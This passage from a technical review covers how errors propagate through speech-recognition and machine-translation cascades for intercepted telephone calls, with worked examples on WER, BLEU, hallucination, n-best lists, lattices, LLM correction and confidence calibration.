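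Answers based on a perfect Telugu transcript scored 3.63 on average, and those based on a transcript from the better of two recognizers scored 3.40. Machine-translating the perfect transcript into English lowered the average more, to 3.05 or 2.74 depending on the translator. With both recognition and translation, the average was between 2.44 and 2.80.

The paper concludes that errors "compound", but its averages allow a more exact description. The table subtracts each score from 3.63.

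| Recognizer | Translator | Loss from recognition alone | Loss from translation alone | Sum of the two | Measured loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Seamless | 0.23 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Seamless | Indic | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| IndicWhisper | Seamless | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| IndicWhisper | Indic | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The losses from the two stages add up with the better recognizer but come to less than their sum with the worse one, as one would expect if either stage alone would have made some of the same questions fail. The combined loss was not clearly greater than the sum in any of the four chains.

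Many errors also had no effect on the score. The better recognizer had a word error rate of 30%, or about two wrong words in a question of average length, but the score stayed the same for 83% of questions, fell for 12% and rose for 5%. Some of the unchanged scores are for questions the model could not have answered anyway. Since the character error rate was only 10%, many of the wrong words were probably off by just a letter or two.

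Adding a stage sometimes improved the final result despite the errors it introduced. Llama 3.1, a smaller model that is weak in Telugu, averaged 1.41 on perfect Telugu transcripts and 1.96 on English text that had been through both a recognizer and a translator. The model was enough better at English to outweigh the recognition and translation errors. A team that tested each stage separately could not have predicted this.

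Translation caused errors even when the transcript was perfect. In Telugu, a question about "our country's first satellite" clearly refers to India, but in English the model answered "Sputnik". Machine translation lowered scores most on questions about culture, from 3.76 to 2.42 with the weaker translator, and least on geography questions, which contain many place names.

An older comparison suggested that extra stages do far more harm. On English audiobooks, Dong and colleagues scored a two-stage chain of recognition and translation at 17.58 BLEU. A three-stage chain, which transcribed individual speech sounds, turned them into words and then translated the words, scored 12.22. The step from sounds to words did very well when tested alone, but in the chain one in ten of the sounds it received was already wrong. Their own single model, which writes a transcript and then a translation, scored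 18.23, but without the million extra sentence pairs used to train it, its lead over the two-stage chain shrank to a quarter of a point. In English to Chinese, the two-stage chain scored slightly higher than the single model.

### Words that nobody spoke

Recognizers can also write sentences when there is no speech. Word error rate cannot measure this, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) therefore uses a hallucination rate, the share of recordings without speech for which the recognizer writes anything.

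The best-known case of a speech recognizer inventing text is Whisper, which OpenAI released publicly. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarizes the main findings. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts had content that nothing in the audio supported, and that roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. They found more of them in recordings with long pauses. In 2025 Barański and colleagues found that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 1% comes from recordings of people talking.

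Whisper can invent text even when there is real speech nearby. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), the source of the 40.3% figure, tested 80 short clips that Whisper transcribed correctly, adding noise or silence before and after the speech. The team chose this design because such padding had already produced many hallucinations.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) attributes Whisper's hallucinations to its training data, 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand. Some stretches of silence, music or noise came with unrelated text, so the model learned to produce fluent sentences from audio without speech. Filtering out audio that seems to contain no speech helps, but it can also remove real speech, so the paper measures both kinds of mistake.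 On a poor telephone line, a strict filter might well delete a quietly spoken condition that an analyst needs, such as "if the road is open".

Much of the text Whisper invents looks harmless, such as repeated acknowledgments, fillers, phrases from subtitles and descriptions of applause, but invented acknowledgments can do more harm in an intercepted conversation. If the other man in the sample call says nothing for several seconds after hearing about the pumps, and the recognizer fills the gap with "okay, okay", the translation will be correct and an extraction stage might reasonably record that he agreed to the delivery. This error would be much harder to spot than a stray line about subtitles because "okay" fits the conversation. Nobody has published a test of this on intercepted calls.

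### One model instead of a chain

If errors arise at the joins between stages, one remedy is to remove the joins and use an end-to-end model. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, set out the theoretical case for such models, starting from what a translator should do in principle. Call the audio X, a possible transcript S and a possible translation T. The best translation is the T that has the highest value of

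Σ P(T | S) × P(S | X),

where the sum runs over every possible transcript. P(S | X) is the probability that the speaker said S, given the audio, and P(T | S) is the probability that T is the right translation of S. There are far too many transcripts to add up, so a simple cascade keeps only the likeliest one.

Keeping one transcript can give the wrong answer even when the recognizer's probabilities are good. Suppose it gives 40% to "fifty pumps", 35% to "fifteen pumps" and 25% to "fifteen pumps" with a different ending on the noun. The two versions with "fifteen" have the same English translation, so together they make "fifteen" 60% likely. The cascade picks the single likeliest transcript and translates "fifty". (Passing on several candidate transcripts is the classic repair within a cascade.)

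Sperber and Paulik name two further weaknesses. The translation system is usually trained on tidy written text, not unpunctuated speech. The formula is also valid only if the transcript contains everything needed for translation, but a transcript leaves out tone and emphasis. "This is my niece, Lucy" can introduce Lucy or be addressed to her. A Japanese translation has to distinguish the two, and only the speaker's voice shows which is meant.

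End-to-end models have a large practical difficulty: they need recordings paired with translations, which are scarce, while a cascade can learn recognition and translation separately from much larger collections. Many supposedly end-to-end models make up for the shortage by also training on transcripts and translated text, which brings back some of the weaknesses they were meant to remove.

For several years the results favored cascades. In the main public contest, the yearly evaluation at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), every system entered in 2024 for translating finished recordings was a cascade, according to *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025). Cascades won again in 2025, and *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) cites that result as a reason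 for entering another one in 2026.

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison outside the contest. It compares six large language models that accept audio directly with 12 cascades and four older end-to-end translation models. The tests covered accents, background noise, hesitant speech, names and mixed languages. Cascades were the most reliable overall, the newest audio-capable language models matched or beat them in some settings, and the older end-to-end models trailed both. The comparison left out very large models, and its only source languages were English, five other major European languages and Chinese. All of these have plenty of training data, and end-to-end models should perform best under that condition.

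Newer results favor end-to-end models more than earlier ones did. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio directly, translated into English better than two cascades did on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. In *HydraQE* (2026), a model that checked translations directly against the audio did better than a chain that first transcribed the audio and then compared the transcript with the translation. That makes sense, because if the transcript wrongly has "fifty", a checker that sees only the transcript will approve the translation "fifty pumps".

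In comparisons like the one with Qwen3-Omni, the cascades used different language models from the end-to-end system, so a better score may come from a better language model rather than from direct access to the audio. Billa avoided this problem by pairing Whisper with the same language model that each openly available end-to-end system contained.

One of those systems, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both put a news story in the wrong one of four categories, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. In most of these shared mistakes, the transcript was correct and the language model misjudged the story. In others, both systems misheard the same word. In one question, both misheard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto. Billa also found the words of the transcript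 inside Ultravox's intermediate calculations, so the model was in effect a cascade with a hidden transcript. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, disagreed with its matching cascade much more often, though that did not make it more accurate.

When background voices were as loud as the speaker, the stronger cascade lost 2.6 percentage points on judging whether a review was favorable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had led by two points in quiet conditions, lost about ten and fell behind. The questions and reviews used synthetic voices, and newer models may cope better. But a cascade can use a recognizer trained on many kinds of bad audio, which is common in intercepted calls. Gemini did beat the cascades at recognizing sarcasm, where the voice itself should help, by 68% to 60%.

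For telephone calls in languages with little training data, current evidence favors keeping the cascade. The case for end-to-end models is strongest where recordings are clear, the language is well covered and tone carries much of the meaning. A single model can still make the same recognition errors as a cascade. When Gemini was given the Telugu quiz questions as audio, it answered a question about the state fruit of Telangana with the name of a festival. The Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. A cascade would have left a transcript containing the wrong word, but Gemini gave only the answer.

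## Why word error rate and BLEU say little about the final report

Engineers can seldom test a whole cascade on real material, so they score its stages one at a time, usually with word error rate for recognition and BLEU for translation. Both scores compare the machine's text with a reference version written by a person. Neither depends on what the next stage does with the text, so an error that ruins the final report can worsen the score less than a harmless change in wording.

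### The two scores on the sample call

Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models on Persian, reports a mean of 232% for one model.

The sample call has 15 words. A real test would use the speaker's own language, but the English shows the problem well enough.

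| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fifty" for "fifteen" | 1 substitution | 1/15 = 6.7% | Wrong quantity |
| "brings" for "is bringing" | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 2/15 = 13.3% | None |
| No "if the road is open" | 5 deletions | 5/15 = 33.3% | A conditional plan becomes a firm one |

The harmless change counts as twice as many errors as the wrong number. The lost condition counts as five errors, but so would five missing "ums" in a longer recording. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) also notes that a missed filler counts the same as a missed negation, but leaves the difference in importance out of its definitions because it is hard to turn into a formula.

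BLEU is

BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighboring words, and p₃ and p₄ are the shares for runs of three and four. BP is a brevity penalty. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the translation. Without the penalty, a system could get a perfect score by printing only the few words it was sure of. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

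If the translation has "fifty", 14 of its 15 words match the reference, as do 12 of its 14 word pairs, 10 of its 13 three-word runs and 8 of its 12 four-word runs. That gives a BLEU score of 80.0. The other rows use the same method and leave out punctuation.

| Translation | BLEU | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Yusuf is bringing fifty pumps..." | 80.0 | Wrong quantity |
| "Yusuf will bring fifteen pumps..." | 79.2 | Correct |
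| "Yusuf is taking fifteen pumps... provided the road is open" | 61.0 | Correct |
| "Yusuf is bringing fifteen pumps to Karim's warehouse on Thursday" | 60.7 | Condition lost |

A translation that drops a negation can score even higher. If the man had said that Yusuf is *not* bringing the pumps, a translation that left out "not" but was otherwise perfect would score 84.2, more than either correct paraphrase. Test designers can reduce the penalty for paraphrase by supplying several reference translations, but few tests have more than a handful.

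The translation that lost the condition scores badly here only because the example is a single sentence. In practice, BLEU adds up the matches and lengths over the whole test before applying the formula. In a test of 1,000 such sentences, with every other translation perfect, one missing condition would lower the score from 100 to 99.97. Word error rate also pools its counts, so a rate of 6.7% over 1,000 calls could mean one wrong word in every call, or 67 entirely wrong calls and 933 perfect ones.

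### Studies that measured the score and the result

Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, tested software that had to identify the type of a spoken question about air travel and fill in fields such as the departure city, which is a simple form of extraction. They ran 469 test questions through a commercial recognizer and changed only its language model, the component that estimates which word sequences are likely. One language model was a conventional one trained on 5,798 sentences. They built the other around the fields, using ready-made grammars for things like cities and dates and about 1,700 hand-labelled sentences.

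| | Conventional model | Model built around the fields | Perfect transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 8.2% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Wrong type of question | 7.9% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Errors in fields | 11.6% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The second model made nearly 50% more word errors than the conventional model, but most of them did no harm. It transcribed "a flight that flies from Memphis" as "a flight the flights from Memphis", and the software still found Memphis. The conventional model transcribed "Alaska airlines" as "last the airlines", and the software missed the airline.

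The advantage in fields almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues switched to a recognizer that suited the recordings better. Word error rates fell to 6.0% and 7.6%, and field errors to 9.0% and 8.8%. They concluded that word error rate is a better guide to field errors when it is low. The model built around the fields had learned that a state often follows a city, so it transcribed "New York City area" as "New York City Arizona", and the software wrongly recorded Arizona as a place the caller had mentioned.

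*Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric* (He, Deng and Acero, 2011) reports the classic experiment for translation. A cascade translated 31 minutes of an English lecture (313 sentences) into Chinese, and the researchers varied how much weight the recognizer gave to its language model. At the setting with the fewest word errors, the word error rate was 19.6% and BLEU was 33.8. With more weight on the language model, the word error rate rose to 24.5%, but BLEU improved by 1.2 points because the transcripts were more grammatical, like the English the translator had learned from. In one sentence the speaker said "wanna". A transcript with "want to" contained two errors by the usual count but led to a better translation, because "want to" is much more common than "wanna" in formal training text.

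The gain in translation quality is real but small. It comes from one lecture and was measured with BLEU, which has the faults described above. A recognizer that relies more on what people usually say may also be more likely to replace a rare name with a common one, and the paper does not count errors in names separately.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from a freight company's AI laboratory, compares three automated agents that negotiate freight rates by telephone. Two were cascades that shared a recognizer, and the third was an end-to-end model, OpenAI's GPT-Live. The team played the same recorded lines, in telephone format, to each agent in 77 calls. They calculated word error rate for all words and again for sums of money alone.

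| Agent | Word error rate | Error rate on sums of money |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade run with Pipecat | 6.0% | 13.0% (16 of 123) |
| Cascade run with LiveKit | 4.9% | 12.6% (14 of 111) |
| GPT-Live | 1.5% | 2.9% (4 of 140) |

The first cascade made roughly 356 word errors, including 16 errors in sums. If each of those 16 had counted as one word error, getting every sum right would have lowered the word error rate only from 6.0% to about 5.8%.

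In one line of the script, the speaker corrected a figure: "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." The recognizer usually dropped the single word *quinientos* ("five hundred"). Of the 12 cascade replies to this line that showed which figure the agent had taken in, 11 used 18,000. The language model had worked from the transcript it was given. The word was always present in GPT-Live's calls. All the lines came from one speaker, so the 77 calls are not independent tests, and the first cascade's true error rate on sums could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 18%.

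In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of transcription and translation errors through to summaries. They ran recorded telephone conversations, mostly between friends and family, through Whisper and a translation model, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a 200-word summary of each. To measure coverage, they had GPT-4o list the most important facts in a human translation of the conversation, and a second model checked how many of those facts the summary contained. The last column compares the summaries of machine output with summaries of the human translations.

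| Language | Word error rate | BLEU after both stages | Coverage, human translation | Coverage, machine output | Share of coverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49.7% | 21.1 | 28.4% | 16.9% | 40% |
| Russian | 34.3% | 21.1 | 50.4% | 36.8% | 27% |
| Mandarin | 34.1% | 17.7 | 40.2% | 35.0% | 13% |
| Spanish | 22.9% | 24.0 | 40.3% | 28.4% | 30% |

Mandarin had the worst BLEU score but lost the least. Spanish had the best word error rate and BLEU score but lost more than twice as much as Mandarin. Russian and Mandarin had nearly the same word error rate, and Russian and Arabic had the same BLEU score, but the losses differed widely within each pair.

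The comparison between languages is rough because the conversations came from different collections. Some of the Mandarin ones lasted half an hour, so a 200-word summary would have left out most of their content in any case. The checking model also makes mistakes, and in a separate test on English calls it accepted more than a third of the statements the conversation did not support. Even so, nobody could have predicted the last column from the two scores.

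Other researchers have found that transcription errors barely affect summaries. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two contests in transcribing meetings, describes summarization as so robust that it is a poor way to judge a transcript. Part of this robustness probably comes from how the summaries are scored. One of the scores in the review, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, much as BLEU does for translations, and a summary that contains the error "fifty pumps" shares nearly all its words with a correct one.

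### When the scores are useful

Once someone has written a reference transcript or translation, a program can use word error rate or BLEU to score many systems against it in seconds, and different teams can compare their results.

The National Virtual Translation Center, which translates material for American intelligence agencies, used word error rate to compare seven recognizers on 13 hours of Arabic, French, Russian and Persian. The recordings were not intercepts, but the center chose them to resemble what it normally receives. Miller, Tzoukermann and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus Creation and Evaluation for Speech-to-Text and Speech Translation*, found many errors that were only differences of spelling. For example, "30" was marked wrong where the reference had "thirty". In Persian, the center's linguists often wrote the standard form of a word while the best recognizer wrote the colloquial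 form, and the mismatch counted as an error.

They left most of these differences alone, arguing that the differences would help and hurt all the engines about equally. They also argued that it was fair to count any departure from the reference because a linguist would have to correct it by hand. That second argument is good for an office where people finish the transcript, but weaker for a cascade, since a translation model may translate both spellings equally well.

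Their results show that a gap in word error rate has to be large before it is worth trusting. On one Persian recording the three engines had word error rates of 33%, 48% and 85%, and those figures alone are enough to reject the last engine. On the first Russian recording, two of the engines were less than a point apart (27.5% and 28.4%), but on the third, the engine that had been slightly ahead was more than six points behind.

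*PARSA-Bench* supports the same moderate view. Models that transcribed Persian more accurately also did better at translation and at picking out names, where the answer depends on the words, but the link was much weaker for tone of voice and cultural knowledge. Sung and colleagues also found that adding recognition errors lowered both BLEU and coverage in all four languages. A large gap in scores between two systems is therefore informative if they processed the same recordings in the same language and the testers applied the same spelling rules. The large fall in SCRIPTS's word error rate on Kazakh surely helped every later stage.

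A single acceptable word error rate for all tasks is harder to defend. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) cites an estimate that summarization tolerates word error rates of somewhere between 7% and 30%, and notes that topic identification works at much higher rates. The Spanish calls, at 23%, fall inside that range, but their summaries still lost 30% of their coverage. Recognition errors caused a little under half of that loss, and translation caused the rest.

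### Measures closer to the task

The simplest alternative is to count errors only in the words that matter, as Popoca Moran and colleagues did with money. The sample call has four names, numbers and dates: "Yusuf", "fifteen", "Karim's" and "Thursday". Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" then gives an error rate of 25%, and the error "brings" isn't counted. But the missing condition isn't counted either, and a missing "not" wouldn't be, because neither contains a name, number or date. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which words matter and mark them in the reference. Each call contains only a few of these words, so a reliable figure requires many calls.

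Counting field errors, as Wang and colleagues did, is a broader version of the same idea. It would catch a lost condition as long as the database has a field for conditions.

Another approach is to have a model judge whether two texts mean the same. *Semantic Distance* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for speech recognition, because word error rate measures only literal correctness. For translation, researchers train a model on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation. Such a metric should score "provided the road is open" higher than BLEU does. It may be less good at catching "fifty", because a sentence with one wrong number is nearly identical to the correct one.

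A learned score also depends on the model that produces it. Akkiraju and colleagues compared several automatic measures with human ratings of answers to their Telugu quiz questions. On a scale where 1 means that a measure ranks the answers exactly as people do, Gemini scored 0.86. BLASER-2.0, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, scored 0.36, about the same as checking whether the answer matched the reference word for word. These were short answers, so the figure doesn't show how well BLASER-2.0 handles translations. When the team replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-12B, a smaller Google model, 46% of answers received a lower mark and 21% a higher one. The smaller model gave "March 23" the lowest possible mark because the reference had "March twenty-three", the same problem as with "30" and "thirty".

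The query weighted value, used to score search in IARPA's MATERIAL programme, depends only on which documents are returned, not on their wording. It starts from 1 and subtracts the share of relevant documents missed and β times the share of irrelevant ones returned. The penalty β sets how many irrelevant documents an analyst should accept to avoid missing a relevant one. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents and ten of them are relevant to a query. Missing one of the ten lowers the score by 0.1. Returning one irrelevant document lowers it by β/9,990, which is about 0.002 when β is 20 and 0.004 when β is 40. A missed document is therefore as bad as about 50 false alarms when β is 20 and 25 when β is 40. If only one document in the collection is relevant, missing it lowers the score by 1, as much as about 500 false alarms when β is 20. This suits intelligence work, where the call that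 matters may be the only one about a delivery.

The measure can reverse a ranking based on BLEU, as it did when McKeown and colleagues compared their Farsi translators, and it is the better guide for a search system. People must judge which documents are relevant to each query, so the measure is much more expensive than either of the older scores. It also only checks whether the search returns the right documents. If the recognizer had written "fifty", a search for "pumps" would still return the call, and the system would get full marks.

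## What a stage could tell the next about its own doubt

When a recognizer passes on only its most likely transcript, the translator cannot distinguish words that had a close alternative from words that had none. Sperber and Paulik call this an early decision, because the system commits to one transcript before using any information the later stages could contribute. Engineers have looked for ways to postpone the decision since the early 1990s.

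### A second call about a lorry

Suppose the recognizer gives "fifty" a probability of 0.55 and "fifteen" 0.45, and the rest of the sample call is clear. That evening a second call shows that Yusuf has borrowed a lorry that holds twenty pumps. The probability that he would choose that lorry might be 0.05 if he had fifty pumps to move and 0.9 if he had fifteen.

The formula for the best translation, which sums over every possible transcript instead of choosing one, can include the second call with one extra factor. The best translation is the T that has the highest value of

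Σ P(T | S) × P(K | S) × P(S | X),

where X is the audio, S is a possible transcript and K is the new fact. P(K | S) is the probability of that fact if S is what the man said. Here only two transcripts matter, and each has one obvious translation.

| | "Fifty" | "Fifteen" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the audio | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability of borrowing this lorry | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.0275 | 0.405 |
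| Share of the total | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The lorry's capacity raises the probability of "fifteen" from 0.45 to 0.94. If the recognizer had passed on only "fifty", the probability of "fifty" would be 0.0275 / 0.0275 = 1, and no later fact could lower it. The database would then hold a delivery of fifty pumps and a lorry with room for twenty, and an analyst who noticed the mismatch would probably assume the lorry made three trips.

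But passing on probabilities creates a new source of error. If a later stage receives the 0.94 without a note that it already takes the lorry into account, and counts the lorry again, the probability of "fifteen" rises to 0.996 without any new evidence. The chain therefore has to store the probability from the audio separately from any probability that context has changed.

### Lists, networks and lattices

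A recognizer can pass its alternatives to the next stage in several forms. The table below adds a second doubtful word to the call, with "Thursday" at 0.80 and "Tuesday" at 0.20.

| What the recognizer passes on | What the translator receives |
|---|---|
| Best guess | "...fifty pumps... on thursday" |
| Best guess with word-level confidence | The same sentence, with 0.55 attached to "fifty" and 0.80 to "thursday" |
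| N-best list (here the best three) | Fifty and Thursday, 0.44; fifteen and Thursday, 0.36; fifty and Tuesday, 0.11 |
| Confusion network | One slot with "fifty" 0.55 and "fifteen" 0.45, another with "thursday" 0.80 and "tuesday" 0.20 |
| Lattice | A graph with the same words on its branches, showing which words can follow which |

Word-level confidence is the easiest of these to pass on, because it adds one number to each word and any database can store it. A low score on "fifty" would prompt a linguist to listen to the word again. But the score doesn't include the alternative word, so the lorry could give a reason to doubt "fifty" without giving a reason to replace it with "fifteen".

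An n-best list is easy to use because each entry is an ordinary sentence, but the entries repeat much of the same text. Ten doubtful words with two options each make 1,024 different sentences, while a confusion network stores the same choices as twenty words in ten slots. However, the network doesn't record which words go together. If a noun takes different endings after "fifteen" and "fifty", the network also allows each number with the wrong ending. A lattice keeps the links between words, but its structure is more complicated, and the next stage has to be able to read it.

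### What translators gained from the alternatives

Most of the work on translating lattices dates from between 2004 and 2019. In *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017) built a neural translator that reads a whole lattice. They tested it on Spanish telephone conversations, which are closer to intercepted speech than most test material is. On two collections of calls, it scored 1.4 and 0.8 BLEU points higher than a strong translator trained on the recognizer's best guesses. A version that received the lattice without the probabilities on its branches gained very little. That makes sense, because most of the extra words in a recognizer's lattice are wrong, and without probabilities the translator has little to help it tell which words to ignore.

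Averages this small can hide large differences in individual sentences. In an example from *Lattice Transformer for Speech Translation* (2019), the recognizer's best guess was translated as "sorry, sorry" when the speaker had said "but in peru". Lattices also helped search in SCRIPTS, the IARPA-funded system.

Translators that read lattices never became standard. Sperber and Paulik argue that much of the progress in speech translation came from better recognizers and better translators, not from closer links between them. Older recognizers combined a model of sounds with a separate model of word sequences and produced a lattice as they worked. Whisper and similar recognizers use a single neural network and don't produce lattices, as Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) point out in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*. These newer recognizers can still list their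 best few candidates.

*When End-to-End is Overkill* (Min, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the words in a reference transcript appear in a list of candidate transcripts. On English speech, the top candidate had 92.0% of the words, the top five together had 94.3%, and the top twenty had 95.5%. The other nineteen candidates therefore recovered fewer than half of the words missing from the first. If "fifteen" is in none of the candidates, a later stage can't use the word "lorry" to choose it.

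They then translated each of the top five candidates into Chinese. The top candidate gave the best translation only 45% of the time, and the fifth did so 12% of the time. Picking the best candidate with hindsight would have raised BLEU from 32.9 to 36.0. In one sentence the recognizer's first choice was "an immutable distributed lecture", while "ledger" appeared further down the list.

The gain they achieved was much smaller. Their ordinary cascade scored 36.8 in the main test. Feeding five candidates to the translator and averaging its calculations raised that to 36.9. Aligning the candidates word by word and briefly retraining the translator raised it to 37.3, compared with 40.2 when the translator worked from perfect transcripts. Evidently, it is harder to pick the right candidate than to get it onto the list. The method adds no parameters to the translator, but it shares the drawback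 that Sperber and Paulik see in translating n-best lists, which is the amount of computation. Processing all five candidates in full takes roughly five times as much as processing one.

### Language models that correct the transcript

A simpler way to use an n-best list is to paste it into a large language model's instructions and ask for a corrected transcript. Hao, Amooie and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) on West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. They trained a recognizer on 5.5 hours of Frisian and gave its five best candidates for each sentence to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

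They asked the model for the correction in two ways. In one, it could only choose a candidate from the list. In the other, it could write its own version of what the speaker had said. They also calculated the lowest word error rate possible when choosing from the five candidates.

| | Public recordings | New recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer's first candidate | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Best possible choice from the five | 9.6% | 18.0% |
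| GPT-5.1 writing freely, at its best | 8.9% | 13.8% |

The new recordings are there to rule out memory. Much of the public Frisian text comes from Wikipedia, which GPT-5.1 may have seen in training. Hao and colleagues therefore recorded four native speakers reading 203 sentences, about half from a storybook with no electronic version that they could find online and the rest written for the study. GPT-5.1 improved these more than the public ones, so it was not simply recalling sentences. (The readings took place in a quiet laboratory, however, and add up to only an hour and a half.)

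Writing freely beat even the best possible choice from the list of candidates because the right word is often missing from it. One speaker said there were only about twenty people at an information evening. None of the five candidates contained the Frisian word for "only", but GPT-5.1 supplied it.

A model that can fill in missing words can also add words that nobody said. On the new recordings, GPT-5.1 corrected 1,129 errors, left 1,498 and introduced 222, or about one new error for every five it removed. It made 55% of the sentences better and 7.5% worse. On the public recordings, choosing from the list improved only 13.6% of sentences but made fewer than 3% worse. There is a good case for choosing from the list when a transcript will go into an intelligence database, because the recognizer proposed every word in the output from the audio. Words the model added itself would be based on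 what people usually say, and they would read smoothly, so they could be hard to notice.

Hao and colleagues do not report errors in names separately, although this kind of correction is most worrying for names. *Error-Aware TF-IDF Retrieval-Augmented Generation for ASR Error Correction* (2026) notes that language models tend to invent text when they meet unknown or rare names. If the man in the sample call had named an obscure village, a correcting model could well replace it with a famous town that sounds similar. One remedy is to look up relevant terms and give them to the model with the transcript. In intelligence work the obvious source of terms is the entity database, but a model given names from it would probably mistake new people for known ones too often.

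The correction also depends on how much of the language the model has learned. Qwen3, a much smaller model with publicly available weights, made the public Frisian transcripts slightly worse. After Hao and colleagues trained it further, it changed almost nothing. Frisian is closely related to Dutch, which has a lot of written text. A language with no such relative may gain less even from a large model.

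Alternatively, the model could rewrite only the words to which the recognizer assigned a low probability. That can work only if the recognizer's probabilities are reliable.

### Calibration

Passing on an exaggerated probability does almost as much damage as passing on none. The evidence about the lorry helped recover "fifteen" partly because the recognizer had given that reading a probability of 0.45. If the recognizer had given "fifty" 0.95 and "fifteen" 0.05, the same evidence would have raised "fifteen" to only 0.49.

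A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the output is right, so that of all the words marked 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the words into groups by confidence and calculates

Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|,

where |B| is the number of words in group B, N is the number of words in all, and accuracy and confidence are the group's averages. Suppose that a recognizer marks 800 words at about 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 200 words at about 0.55, of which 40% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.07.

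A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. A recognizer that marks every word 0.85 and gets 85% of them right has an error of zero, but its scores give no hint of which words to check. For that reason Huo and colleagues also report normalized cross entropy, which is

(H_base − H_cond) / H_base.

H_base measures the uncertainty about each word for someone who knows only the overall share of correct words. H_cond measures the uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the confidence scores, and it rises steeply when a wrong word has a high score. The result is 1 for perfect scores, 0 for scores that add nothing and negative for misleading scores.

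Huo and colleagues added noise that rises and falls like speech to 400 recorded English sentences and ran them through a mid-sized version of Whisper. At moderate noise, Whisper's confidence scores stayed fairly reliable even as the transcripts got worse. Once the noise had about three times the power of the speech or more, 11% of the output was wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. Normalized cross entropy was 0.064, which means the scores gave almost no information about whether the output was correct. The team had removed obvious hallucinations, and including them would probably have made the results look worse.

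They then trained a small model to spot scores that were likely to be too high and lower only those, using temperature scaling. This method divides the recognizer's raw scores by a number greater than 1 before they are turned into probabilities, which narrows the gaps. With a divisor of 2, a choice between 0.95 and 0.05 becomes 0.81 and 0.19, and with those figures the lorry would raise the probability of "fifteen" to about 0.80. Expected calibration error fell from 0.086 to 0.036, and normalized cross entropy tripled to 0.19. But the scores were hardly any better at separating right words from wrong ones. At the cutoff where the share of wrong words accepted equaled the share of right words rejected, both shares were still about 28%.

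Another approach is to train a recognizer to rate its own words. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining Whisper to take a recording and its transcript and give each word a confidence score. A tiny version matched a strong existing method on familiar material and beat it on eight unfamiliar data sets, and a large version did better still. The results on unfamiliar material matter most here, because an agency is unlikely to have much speech with checked transcripts from people it has just started listening to.

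Asking a model whether it has understood the audio works badly. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, added more and more noise to speech and asked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio directly, whether its transcript of each recording would be reliable. It usually answered yes, even for recordings it then transcribed very badly. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example first helped only a little.

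However, the numbers the model computes from the sound, before it produces any words, did contain signs of likely errors. Javadi and colleagues trained a very small classifier on those numbers to sort recordings into four classes, from a perfect transcript to one with more than 30% word errors. On speech and noise from sources it had not trained on, it scored 78 out of 100 on a measure that weights the four classes equally, against 66 for the best existing method. Using the exact noise level instead scored only 52, because the same noise causes many errors in some sentences and few in others. An analyst could therefore infer little about a transcript's accuracy from a label such as "poor line" on the intercepted call.

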